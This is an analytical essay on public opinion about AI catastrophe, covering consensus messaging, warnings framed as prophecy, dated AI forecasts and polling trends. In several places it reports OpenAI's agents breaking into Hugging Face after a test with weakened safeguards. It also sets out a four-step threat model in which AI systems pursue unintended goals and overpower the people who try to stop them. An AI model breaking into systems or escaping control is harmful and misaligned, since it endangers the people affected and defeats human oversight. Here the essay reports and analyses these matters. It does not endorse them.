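The public is sometimes less pessimistic than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts may have a clearer idea of how cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure could do that much harm. The public seems to consider the largest disasters more likely than experts do, and moderate ones less likely, though the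 two results come from different surveys.

These surveys can't show that voters worry because they think experts do, since they did not measure how many experts people thought were worried. That belief is the one a consensus message is meant to change.

### The gateway belief model

The main theory of how consensus messages work is the gateway belief model, which researchers developed to explain messages about climate change. It has four steps:

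1. A message tells people what share of scientists agree on a claim.
2. People who had guessed too low raise their estimate of that share.
3. The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe the claim themselves, and to worry about it.
4. Belief and worry make them more willing to support public action.

The estimate in the second step is called the "gateway" because the message is supposed to affect everything else through it. The model therefore applies only if experts agree strongly and the public underestimates that agreement.

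Climate change meets both conditions. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither statement. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that 85% of scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. The table shows the effect of the 97% message, and how many people out of 100 a person in the middle would pass if their answer changed by that much.

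| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | People passed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 18 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 4 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 2 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 2 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 1 |

The last effect is so small that it may well be zero. About a fifth of the first effect seems to reach people's belief that humans cause climate change, and about a fifth of that reaches their support for action. The gateway model would predict this if each step passed on only part of the change. But the experiment could not test the steps themselves, because the researchers had not measured all the participants' beliefs beforehand.

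People on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists changed their estimates of agreement more than others, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. This suggests that such messages can also reach people who don't already agree. However, the samples came from social media, and 68% of participants had a university degree.

The statement about a crisis did not increase people's worry or their support for action. One likely reason is that participants had already guessed that 84% of scientists saw a crisis, so they had little to correct. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, since earlier studies found that even a little visible dissent weakens a consensus message. No survey of AI researchers has found anything close to 88% agreement that AI threatens human survival.

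### What agreement says about the experts

A message about consensus also gives people information about the scientists. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, reasoned that scientists may be nearly unanimous because they are skilled and the evidence led them to the same answer, or because they are biased and would give that answer whatever the evidence. Someone who hears that 97% of scientists agree has to decide which explanation is more likely.

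Orchinik and colleagues asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed it themselves, how skilled the scientists were and how biased they were. Among the 847 who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by an average of 0.24 points, the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11 points.

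Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect on belief, and most of that came from perceived skill. In two further experiments the shares were 40% and 9%, so the true share is uncertain. These estimates also depend on statistical modelling, because the researchers did not randomly assign how skilled or biased each person thought the scientists were.

When the imagined share of experts who agreed rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change. Some may have found 99% suspicious. But two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point on average, so small, careless slider movements could produce many of these apparent reversals. Such movements are less likely to explain why belief fell across the whole range among about a quarter of participants.

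A short paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by another 2.4 points, whatever the level of agreement. It seems to have worked by making scientists who accept climate change look more skilled and dissenters look less skilled. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on belief. Research on AI catastrophe has no comparable history of measurement, so one of the more promising ways to strengthen a consensus message isn't available.

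### What an honest message about AI could say

Researchers have begun to test messages about scientific consensus on AI, though on its benefits rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), in *Science Communication*, reports two experiments based on the gateway belief model. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, which went along with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through both, the messages indirectly increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness.

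The consensus message worked more through hope among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, and more through beliefs among those who doubted it. A message about danger would have to work through worry instead, and might lead people to support limits on AI research rather than more of it. These experiments are therefore good evidence that people will listen to a consensus message about AI, but poor evidence of what they would do after hearing an alarming one.

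The surveys also show how a true consensus message can give a false picture of the field to someone who hears only that message. An AI company could say that 87% of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues think the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. A campaigner could reply that most of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both statements are accurate, and they hardly conflict. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

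An honest message based on these surveys might read: "Most AI researchers who answered surveys think their field should take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and most want more research on safety. They disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and when it could happen, and nobody has a reliable way to work it out." The first sentence rests on Field's 77% and Grace and colleagues' 70%. The message would be false if it added that experts want AI development to slow down. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% said the current speed would.

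Even the first sentence will impress people less than the 97% figure for climate change. If the results of Orchinik and colleagues carried over to AI, a message reporting 70% agreement would leave belief about 6 points lower than one reporting 97%. People would also rate the scientists about 4 points less skilled and 3 points less biased. The losses in belief and perceived skill are modest, and the lower perceived bias could be useful because few Americans strongly trust AI scientists to act in their interest. However, these figures come from imagined disagreement about climate change, and people may react differently to real disagreement about a subject they know less well.

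The public can easily discover a disagreement that a campaigner leaves out, since LeCun is as distinguished as Hinton and also gives interviews. Someone who has been told that experts agree on the danger of extinction, and then hears LeCun dismiss it, has reason to distrust whoever told them so. If people already know that researchers disagree about the size of the danger, they have nothing to correct when they hear him, and can still accept that most researchers want it taken seriously. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving some people only the first sentence of the message and others both, and then showing everyone an interview with a well-known sceptic.

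A truthful message could also reduce concern. If most people already believe that nearly all AI experts expect a catastrophe, hearing that the experts' median answer is 5% would make them think experts are less worried, and under the gateway model their own concern would then fall. A campaigner who used the message only when it raised alarm would be using experts to advertise a cause.

Any such message should also say when the experts were surveyed. The median answer of 5% dates from October 2023, nearly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the researchers may now think the danger is greater, and others may worry less after seeing current systems. Presenting 5% as what experts think today would be guessing that the median hasn't changed.

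## AI warnings as prophecy

Most people first hear about AI catastrophe from someone who announces that a great change is near and that people must act before it comes, rather than from the median estimate in a survey. Prophets have spoken this way for thousands of years, and the resemblance helps explain why some speakers attract followers. Critics also use it to suggest that warnings about AI are false or unimportant, but it doesn't show that they are.

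### Prophets, priests and companies

In *The Sociology of Religion*, Weber defined a prophet as a charismatic individual who proclaims a religious doctrine or a divine command because of a personal mission. A priest may teach the same doctrine, but draws authority from serving a sacred tradition and belongs to an organisation that outlives its members. Weber observed that hardly any prophets had come from the priesthood.

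Among people who warn about AI, Yudkowsky comes closest to Weber's prophet. He has no degree, and he built his following by writing essays for years. Scientists who sign a committee's report are closer to priests, since most readers trust the committee and would accept the report if someone else had signed it. Hinton is a rare example of a prophet who came from the scientific establishment, and people listen to him partly because he holds its highest honours.

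AI warnings differ from prophecy in where the message comes from. Yudkowsky publishes arguments that anyone can criticize, whereas a prophet passes on a revelation that listeners cannot examine. Scientific committees are also unlike the priests who guard a revelation against change, because they are supposed to revise their conclusions. Weber put teachers such as Socrates, who had disciples but no revealed mission, in a separate category. Most people who warn about AI belong in that category, if they fit anywhere in his scheme.

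Weber also distinguished two kinds of prophet. An ethical prophet, such as Muhammad, delivers the will of a god and demands obedience as a duty. An exemplary prophet, such as the Buddha, shows others the way to salvation by living it. Yudkowsky's demand that governments halt the development of advanced AI sounds like ethical prophecy, while employees who resign in protest set an example. A monk who follows the Buddha's path can reach liberation whatever his neighbours do, but an engineer who leaves an AI company faces the same danger from AI as before, because the danger depends on what everyone else builds. Setting an example is therefore not enough, and Coxon thinks a ban on more capable models may be necessary.

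Prophets of both kinds needed proof of their calling, and many offered miracles or successful predictions. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) explain that the Hebrew Bible has three main tests for a false prophet: speaking for the wrong god, speaking for the right god without a commission, and making predictions that fail. Only the last test depends on events, and the other two resemble a check of credentials. Lagerkvist and her co-authors conclude that true AI prophets will become known only when their predictions come true. People could apply that test to a prediction about jobs, but not to one about human extinction, because no one would be left to confirm it.

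Weber thought charisma could exist in its pure form only at the start of a movement. Followers want their community to last and to provide them with a living, so they create posts, rules and a regular income. When the leader dies or leaves, they have to look for a successor, accept one the leader named, or attach the charisma to an office. Weber called this process routinisation.

OpenAI faced a test of this kind in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. The board had the legal authority, but nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Their threat looks like loyalty to a charismatic leader, but many were also about to sell shares at a price that his departure put at risk, and Weber expected followers' material interests to matter too.

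Routinisation, the process by which a loose following turns into an institution, fits campaigners better than it fits AI companies. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays gathered on an online forum, LessWrong, and some now work for formal organisations with paid staff. OpenAI and Anthropic had backers and salaried staff from the start.

A warning may last longer once an organisation exists to spread it. Lone prophets can change their minds, but the staff of a group that raises money to prevent extinction would lose their jobs if the danger turned out to be small. An organisation can also publish its old forecasts and invite outsiders to find mistakes in them, which few prophets have done.

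### The apocalyptic pattern

The best-known name for the comparison comes from the title of a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI," by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, who later expanded the article into a book. He studied popular science books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that human minds would one day live on in machines. As Lagerkvist and colleagues report, Geraci identified four features of apocalyptic thought: a world split in two, a painful sense of alienation from it, a new world that ends the split, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. In the books he studied, machines supplied the new bodies, and evolution replaced God as the guarantee that the new world would come.

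Geraci was describing optimists, whereas a forecast of human extinction includes the destruction but not the paradise that follows in an apocalypse. In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, the faithful survive or rise again, but in Yudkowsky's forecast everyone dies, including the people who believe him.

Lagerkvist and her co-authors, who work in media studies, biblical studies and philosophy, extend the idea to today's gloomier mood. They studied posts on X, books, interviews and news articles by or about figures such as Altman, Musk, Hinton, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They began with men who were prominent in the international press in 2023, then followed leads through the previous decade and into 2024. They read the material closely, in the tradition of biblical scholarship, first looking for recurring images and themes and then asking what purposes this way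 of speaking serves today.

They found what they call "prophetic memory", a stock of patterns from the Bible that speakers in a culture shaped by it use without intending to or noticing. For example, they compare Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" with Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. They compare Altman's habit of saying what "we'll see" in the coming years with the speech of a biblical seer. They also find the biblical mixture of doom and hope in Altman, who promised in 2022 that AI would help cure all diseases and a year later signed the statement on extinction.

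Some of these parallels are closer than others. Harari's talk of darkness does recall Jeremiah's, but the future tense is a weak parallel because anyone who talks about the future has to use it. Lagerkvist and her co-authors acknowledge that Altman's phrases sound commonplace, but reply that what matters is who says them. Yet one of their examples, though its wording may echo the Bible, is an ordinary business forecast that readers could check. In September 2022, Altman predicted that language models would seriously challenge Google's search engine. ChatGPT came out two months later, and Google soon treated it as a threat.

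The theory also accommodates evidence that might count against it. Harari denies that he is a prophet, and Lagerkvist and her co-authors point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. If a speaker resembles a prophet whether he accepts the title or refuses it, his refusal is not evidence either way. The sampling has a similar weakness. The researchers searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", and chose texts that showed the style they wanted to study. They say they did not aim for a comprehensive survey, so their article shows that apocalyptic language about AI exists, but not how common it is.

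Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, lays out the pattern in six stages.

| Stage | In religion | In stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are unhappy with a fallen world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A prophet tells people to prepare | Superintelligence is coming |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a final battle | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
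| Intervention | A divine figure saves the worthy | Researchers learn to align AI with human values |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, and life without a body |

Thelot assembles this story from people who disagree with one another. The flawed body and the digital paradise come mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the fourth stage comes from people who fear there will be no paradise. In *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, an essay in the Marty Center's publication *Sightings*, Russell Johnson explains the mixture by arguing that AI doomsaying is faith in technology disguised as fear of it. That may describe a company head who promises both disaster and rescue, but it is a strange description of someone who wants to ban the technology.

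### Does the resemblance count against a warning?

Thelot infers from these similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a warning can follow an ancient pattern and still be true. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers did find an asteroid on course for Earth, they would announce a coming catastrophe, tell people to prepare, and offer salvation through the work of a few experts. Their warning would fit most of the six stages, and the way to check it would be to measure the asteroid's orbit.

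A better argument starts from the record of failed predictions. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and every date that has passed was wrong. People evidently invent apocalypses easily, so we should expect some prophecies of AI doom even if AI is safe. This raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so a bare announcement that the end is near should hardly change anyone's mind. But even a ratio of 1 would leave a listener's estimate of the risk unchanged, so the record of failed predictions is no reason to lower it.

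The list is also less damning than it looks. It could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it. It leaves out forecasts of AI progress, too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that these forecasts have recently tended to underestimate progress.

Unlike most religious prophecies, some warnings about AI come with reasons. Lagerkvist and her co-authors describe Hinton's change of mind in 2023 as a flash of insight, because he said he had "suddenly switched" his views. But he also explained that he changed his mind because many copies of one digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which human brains cannot do. An engineer can verify this, and a critic can accept it and still deny that it makes AI dangerous.

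The broader case for worry also breaks down into steps:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. The makers will fail to notice or correct this in time.
4. The systems will be able to overpower everyone who tries to stop them.

Researchers can partly test the first three steps on current systems. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for weaker versions of the second and third. Nobody has tested the fourth, and a forecaster who sounds equally sure of all four is relying on something other than evidence. This criticism is more useful than comparing the forecaster to Jeremiah, because it identifies the part of the argument that needs work.

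Critics can reply that they are mainly asking who gains from such talk. In *Conjuring the End* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people who could credibly claim secret knowledge of humanity's future have always held great power. On this view, those who want to speed up AI and those who fear extinction are alike because both treat powerful AI as inevitable and both attract investment to it. Schwarz sees the story as "ultimately, about money". Thelot also raises the question of fairness, asking who would get to live in the promised utopia and observing that its best-known visionaries are overwhelmingly Western men.

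This reply has force even if the warnings are true. A true warning can make its speaker powerful, and people thinking about the end of the world may not ask who wrote the proposed rules. But Schwarz's argument fits some speakers much better than others. Investors and company heads profit when people believe that superintelligence is inevitable, but campaigners for a ban say governments can still prevent it, and an employee who gives up shares to criticise a company is not raising its value.

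The critics' claims about power also depend on how audiences respond. Lagerkvist and her co-authors suggest that prophetic language makes AI seem less frightening, because a force that has prophets must want to communicate. Johnson and Schwarz make claims about faith and belief. None of them measured whether a warning in biblical style persuades, reassures or alarms people more than the same warning in plain words.

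Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying an audience in *Prompts and Prayers*. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums and used a language model to extract 7,857 statements with a religious or spiritual meaning. One user called the arrival of superintelligence the "Rapture of the Nerds", and others discussed whether AI was a god or the Antichrist. But the researchers had searched for phrases such as "AI god" and "worship AI", so religious language was bound to turn up. Their data show that some people think about AI in these terms. Engagious's focus groups, after hearing a script that mentioned science fiction, thought of *Terminator* and *Star Trek*, so film and television may now influence how Americans picture the danger more than the Bible does.

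### When a prophecy fails

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known study of what believers do after a prophecy fails. It is about a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The researchers and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers.

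No saucer came. Early that morning Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now telephoned reporters and tried to win converts. Festinger and his co-authors attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts. A person who has given up a great deal for a belief, and has fellow believers for support, can ease the discomfort by persuading more people that it is true.

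*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with newly unsealed notes from Festinger's archive and with UFO magazines of the time, and finds that much of this story is wrong. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had sent announcements to publishers, and a magazine printed two of his letters about the prophecy. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself recorded "a great deal of proselytizing". The group did contact the press after the saucers failed to appear, but it had already been seeking publicity before then.

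The belief did not last long either. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. She went on to teach for decades under another name. In the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled, she neither defends the prophecy nor mentions the message that explained its failure.

The researchers had also influenced the events they were describing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, Riecken made a sarcastic remark about one of her messages and walked out, and she fell into despair. When he returned and said his doubts were gone, she cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, had won over members with an invented dream about a flood.

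Kelly accuses the researchers of deliberately misrepresenting the case. In *When Criticism Fails*, Baggio and Amouroux (2026) accept that his wider criticism may be right but think the archive cannot prove intent. They quote notes in which Riecken repeatedly refuses to deliver messages or explain the prophecy, and they suggest that his remark at about four in the morning was a lapse by a tired, bored observer. They may be right about his motives, but *When Prophecy Fails* is still poor evidence about believers because Riecken, who co-wrote it, helped set off the reaction it describes.

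Other failed prophecies do not support the theory either. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group that did not turn to recruiting after its apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruitment suffered. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) concludes from the published cases that a group most often ends after its prophecy fails. Some scholars of religion still maintain that most groups survive, but Kelly argues that survivorship bias has misled them, because a group that lasts is easier to find and study than one that falls apart within weeks. He also argues that groups do better if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if it rests on a leader's own revelations.

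Whether a belief survived depends on how broadly it is defined. Martin and the Laugheads stopped believing in the predicted flood but went on believing in messages from space, and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead of their bodies. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy, so he concludes that they abandoned it, though someone interested in the wider belief could say it survived.

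If people who fear AI expect superintelligence by the end of 2027 and it does not come, they may give up the date but still be afraid. That would be reasonable if they had separate evidence for the danger, but evasive if the date was their main reason for worrying.

### Forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has changed its dates several times and published the changes. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's own assessment published in February, found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group calculated that if this continued, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, new data had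 raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the scenario's.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, well after the date in the scenario. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April he moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the dates barely changed, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their old method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. They added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

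The largest change came on 10 November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This later milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every author forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed progress.

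Their main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, 1.9 times the earlier pace of about 15. It guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of its scenario.

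These numbers are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end, AI would be adding less than a tenth to the pace of progress. The 80% is an explicit guess. METR also left the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change out of the public version of its report, so readers cannot check that part of the argument.

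Even so, the AI Futures Project's record differs from the way Martin's group handled its failure. The project left its old forecasts online with dates and numbers attached, whereas Martin's later books omitted hers. The project accepted that slow progress in 2025 counted against its scenario, and it invited readers to correct its mistakes. It made the November change because of another organisation's measurement, which could have come out the other way. No observation could have counted against Martin's new message, since an ordinary dry day in Chicago was what it predicted.

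Regular updates can also protect a forecaster from ever being proved wrong. Someone who always puts human-level AI three years away can revise the date every year and never miss it. A median date isn't wrong just because the event comes later, since the forecaster gave the event only a 50% chance of happening by then. To test a group like this, outsiders have to score many of its forecasts together, including the ones that failed. The AI Futures Project has made that possible for the pace of AI progress, but not for whether people would keep control.

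The same person can make careful forecasts and speak with a prophet's emotion. When Kokotajlo shared the November update, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. Weber thought emotional preaching distinguished prophets from philosophers, and Kokotajlo's feelings may well reach people who would never look at a forecasting model. If the numbers improve, listeners who share his feelings because they looked at the forecast can calm down, but those responding only to his distress will stay upset until he calms down.

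### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

When the flood did not come, Martin claimed that her group had prevented it. Awkwardly, honest forecasters may one day need to say something similar. A campaigner whose warnings lead to strict AI laws will make the same claim if no catastrophe follows.

A prediction can change what people do, and so change whether it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction self-fulfilling if people's reactions make it true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction is self-defeating if people's reactions make it false. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious that his prophecy has not come true.

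Most warnings about AI are conditional, even when they do not sound it. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone will die "if we go ahead on this". If people do not go ahead and nobody dies, that outcome will not show whether he was right, because it is consistent both with his warning and with there never having been any danger.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a period without a disaster should count as evidence about AI risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current AI systems are dangerous, so they are dangerous in 100 of 1,000 equally likely worlds. If they are dangerous, the chance of a major disaster within five years is 90% without precautions and 20% with them. If they are safe, there will be no disaster.

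| What people do | Dangerous worlds with no disaster | All worlds with no disaster | Chance that AI was dangerous after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take no precautions | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Take precautions | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |

If people ignored the warning and nothing happened, they should nearly stop believing it. If they acted on it and nothing happened, their belief should fall only from 10% to about 8%. A sceptic who treats the second case like the first will abandon precautions that may be working. A campaigner who treats the second case as proof that the precautions worked is also mistaken, because it is slight evidence against the danger.

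Better evidence comes from comparing those who took precautions with those who did not. In the late 1990s computer experts warned that old software would fail on 1 January 2000 because it stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warning had been a hoax, while many programmers replied that they had fixed the problem. The fault was real, and anyone could see it by changing the date on a test machine. But countries that spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, so the predictions of widespread collapse were probably exaggerated.

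It also helps if researchers can measure the cause of a danger separately from the disaster. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists later found the damage over Antarctica, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. Researchers have since measured a decline in ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, so they can tell that the treaty is working without letting the ozone layer collapse.

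AI researchers can do something similar for some risks by running the same model with and without a safeguard in a sealed test and counting how often it misbehaves. These tests can be dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of models with weakened safeguards. Comparing countries will not work for extinction, because one country's uncontrolled AI could kill people in all the others.

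Warnings can also help bring about the outcome they are meant to prevent. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the creation of human-level AI, partly by getting many people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the effect is plausible, because someone who hears that superintelligence is possible and could rule the world may decide to build it before a rival does.

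Jedlička mainly objects that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe tend to treat the public as onlookers. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may strike, voters may demand limits, and people who depend on the AI industry may organise to defend it. These reactions can begin long before any superintelligence exists, because people respond to what they expect. A forecaster who ignores them may be wrong about AI even if they predict every technical trend correctly.

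The AI Futures Project partly allows for this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The assumption is sensible, but it also gives the project a possible excuse if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher. Readers can judge such an excuse fairly only if forecasters say beforehand how large a slowdown would count and how long a delay they would expect it to cause.

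## Whether opinion over time follows speakers or events

To find out whether famous speakers or events drive public fear of AI, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly in the same words, and few have done so. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and still listed the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

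### Polls on AI danger

The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results. The table compares them with the September polls by Quinnipiac and by AP-NORC, whose figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

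| Question | Poll | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 52% more concerned | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 |
| Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 71% fewer | 64% in 2024 |
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned | None given |
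| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | 53% more harm | "Little changed" since 30 March |
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% too fast | None given |

Nearly all of the rise on Pew's first question came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of people more concerned than excited went from 38% to 52%. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, with large movements in opposite directions offsetting each other.

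| Age | More concerned, 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

In 2023 concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, as one would expect if everyone were reacting to the same news. Since then it has risen another 13 points among people under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. No single speaker or event easily explains both changes. Fear for jobs probably accounts for some of the rise in the younger group, where the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 61% to 73% in two years. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, even as their overall concern fell.

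Pew asks people which of two feelings is stronger, so someone who becomes both more frightened and more excited may give the same answer as before. The two feelings do seem to rise together. Stanford HAI reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share of people worldwide who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, while the share who said the products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

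Small differences in question wording can affect poll results more than years of news. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 35% of Americans called AI a good thing, but only 18% thought it was having a positive effect on the world. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe, and one of their main reasons was that it gives inaccurate information, which has little to do with catastrophe. AP-NORC asked people to choose among three descriptions of the current speed of AI development, and 64% chose "too fast". The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four courses of action, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. A graph combining the two results would show a 13-point difference that may come entirely from the questions.

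### When warnings and incidents arrive together

An interrupted time series is a method for estimating an event's effect from repeated measurements. Researchers fit a trend to the readings before the event, extend it forward, and treat the gap between it and the later readings as the effect. Pew's figures before the jump were 37% and 38%, so the trend would have reached 39% in 2023. The actual figure was 52%, 13 points higher.

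This calculation shows that something changed, but not what. Two readings can't show how much the figure normally varies. With ten earlier readings, researchers could say how unusual a 13-point gap was, but the gap would still reflect everything that happened between the surveys.

| Period | Prominent warnings | Incidents and new abilities | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Hinton leaves Google, and scientists and lab leaders sign the statement on extinction | ChatGPT spreads and GPT-4 appears | Pew before and after |
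| July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Pew just before, in late June |
| 8 September to mid-September 2026 | Coxon resigns, and Amodei calls for a slowdown | | Politico, 13–15 September |
| Late September 2026 | | | AP-NORC and Quinnipiac |

In 2023 people were trying ChatGPT for the first time while the inventors of the technology were warning about it. Either could have produced the whole rise in concern, and a yearly national survey cannot separate their effects, however it is analyzed.

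The summer of 2026 offered a better sequence, because about seven weeks passed between the news from Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. A pollster who asked the same question in June, August and late September could have measured the response to the incident and then the response to the warnings. None of the series above has readings at all three times. The August reading might also have missed the incident's effect, since most people in Engagious's focus groups that month had not heard of it. Many Americans may have learned about the rogue agents only when Amodei and others cited them in September. In that case, any change in opinion would have depended on both the event and the speakers who publicized it, and could not be credited to either alone.

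Quinnipiac's question about daily life does cover the whole period, and the answers hardly changed. On 10 September, when Coxon's post was going viral, *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described fears about AI as "rapidly spreading". But at the end of September, about as many people expected AI to do them more harm than good as in March. This is some evidence against the idea that a viral warning makes people gloomier about AI in general.

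It is much weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe. An attack on a company that hosts AI models has little effect on most people's daily lives, so a well-informed person could have become more worried about human survival without changing their answer. VandeHei and Allen made a similar distinction when they called AI underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% on human survival is more relevant, but there is no reading from before July to compare it with. The same poll, taken after weeks of news about agents out of control, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

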